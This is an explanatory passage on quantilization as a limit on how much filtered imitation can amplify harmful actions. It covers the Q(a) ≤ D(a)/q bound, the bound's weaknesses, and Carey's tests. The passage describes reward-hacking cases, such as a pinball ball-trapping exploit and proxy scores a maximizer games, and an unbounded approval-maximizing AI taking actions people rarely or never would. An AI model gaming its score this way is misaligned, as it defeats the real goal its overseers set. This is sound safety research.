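A bad judge can do only limited harm through selection. Jessica Taylor derived the limit in a 2016 paper on quantilizers, which *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as what people usually do. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes the same procedure as ranking demonstrations and imitating the top fraction, which is filtered cloning.

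If D(a) is how often action a occurs in the base distribution and Q(a) is how often the quantilizer takes it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose 10 of 10,000 demonstrations contain a harmful act and the engineer keeps the best 1,000. In the worst case, all 10 are kept, and the act's frequency rises from 0.1% to 1%. Selection cannot add demonstrations of an act, so a policy that copies the top tenth of demonstrations can perform any given act at most ten times as often as a policy that copies all of them. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times.

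The limit holds however bad the judge is. Mathieu and colleagues used 0.8% of their recordings in the second stage, so a model that perfectly copied only those recordings could use any particular strategy at most 127 times as often as a model that perfectly copied the full set.

An AI that searches without limit for the action with the highest approval has no such bound. If people would take that action once in a million attempts, the AI may take it every time, a millionfold increase. It may also take an action that no person ever would. *When to use quantilization* presents Taylor's proof that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score for a given limit on how much more frequent any action may become.

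The bound also applies to harm that the score doesn't measure. If this harm averages k per attempt among the demonstrators, it averages at most k/q after selecting the top fraction q. For example, if the unmeasured harm averages 1 point per attempt, copying the top tenth could raise it to 10, so selection is certain to be an improvement only if it raises the measured score by more than 9 points.

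The limit is less protective than it may seem, for several reasons:

- It applies to sampling, not to greedy choice. If 6% of demonstrators take a harmful action and all of them are in the top tenth, they make up 60% of it. A sampling copy then takes the action 60% of the time, while a greedy copy takes it every time.
- It says little about common errors. An error that already occurs in a tenth of the demonstrations can become universal.
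- It multiplies when engineers repeat the selection. If they keep the top tenth of the copy's own attempts and train on those, the combined limit is a hundredfold.
- It multiplies over a sequence too, if engineers select single actions and not whole attempts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate the resulting policy.

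Selection can also remove good behavior, and the formula doesn't limit how much. If a judge rewards only speed, selection may exclude everyone who stops to double-check. Carey proved that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the score can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only plain imitation of everyone has a guarantee. The demonstrators' average may be acceptable only because some of them do unmeasured good that offsets the harm others do. Selection might remove the people who do that good.

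Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each scored by a poor measure of the real goal. In one task, a robot had to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. In another, a car had to reach a finish line quickly, but the score measured how far to the right it was. The third was video pinball, where a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Programs that maximized these scores by reinforcement learning did badly at the real goals, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks.

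Selection helped much less when compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. Copying the top 1% of the hopping demonstrations clearly worked better than copying all of them, but keeping larger shares made little difference. On the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee covered only pinball, and it limits harm but doesn't ensure an improvement. It also assumes perfect imitation. There were only 380 pinball recordings, so the top tenth contained 38 and the top hundredth about four, and this shortage of data probably contributed to the weak result.
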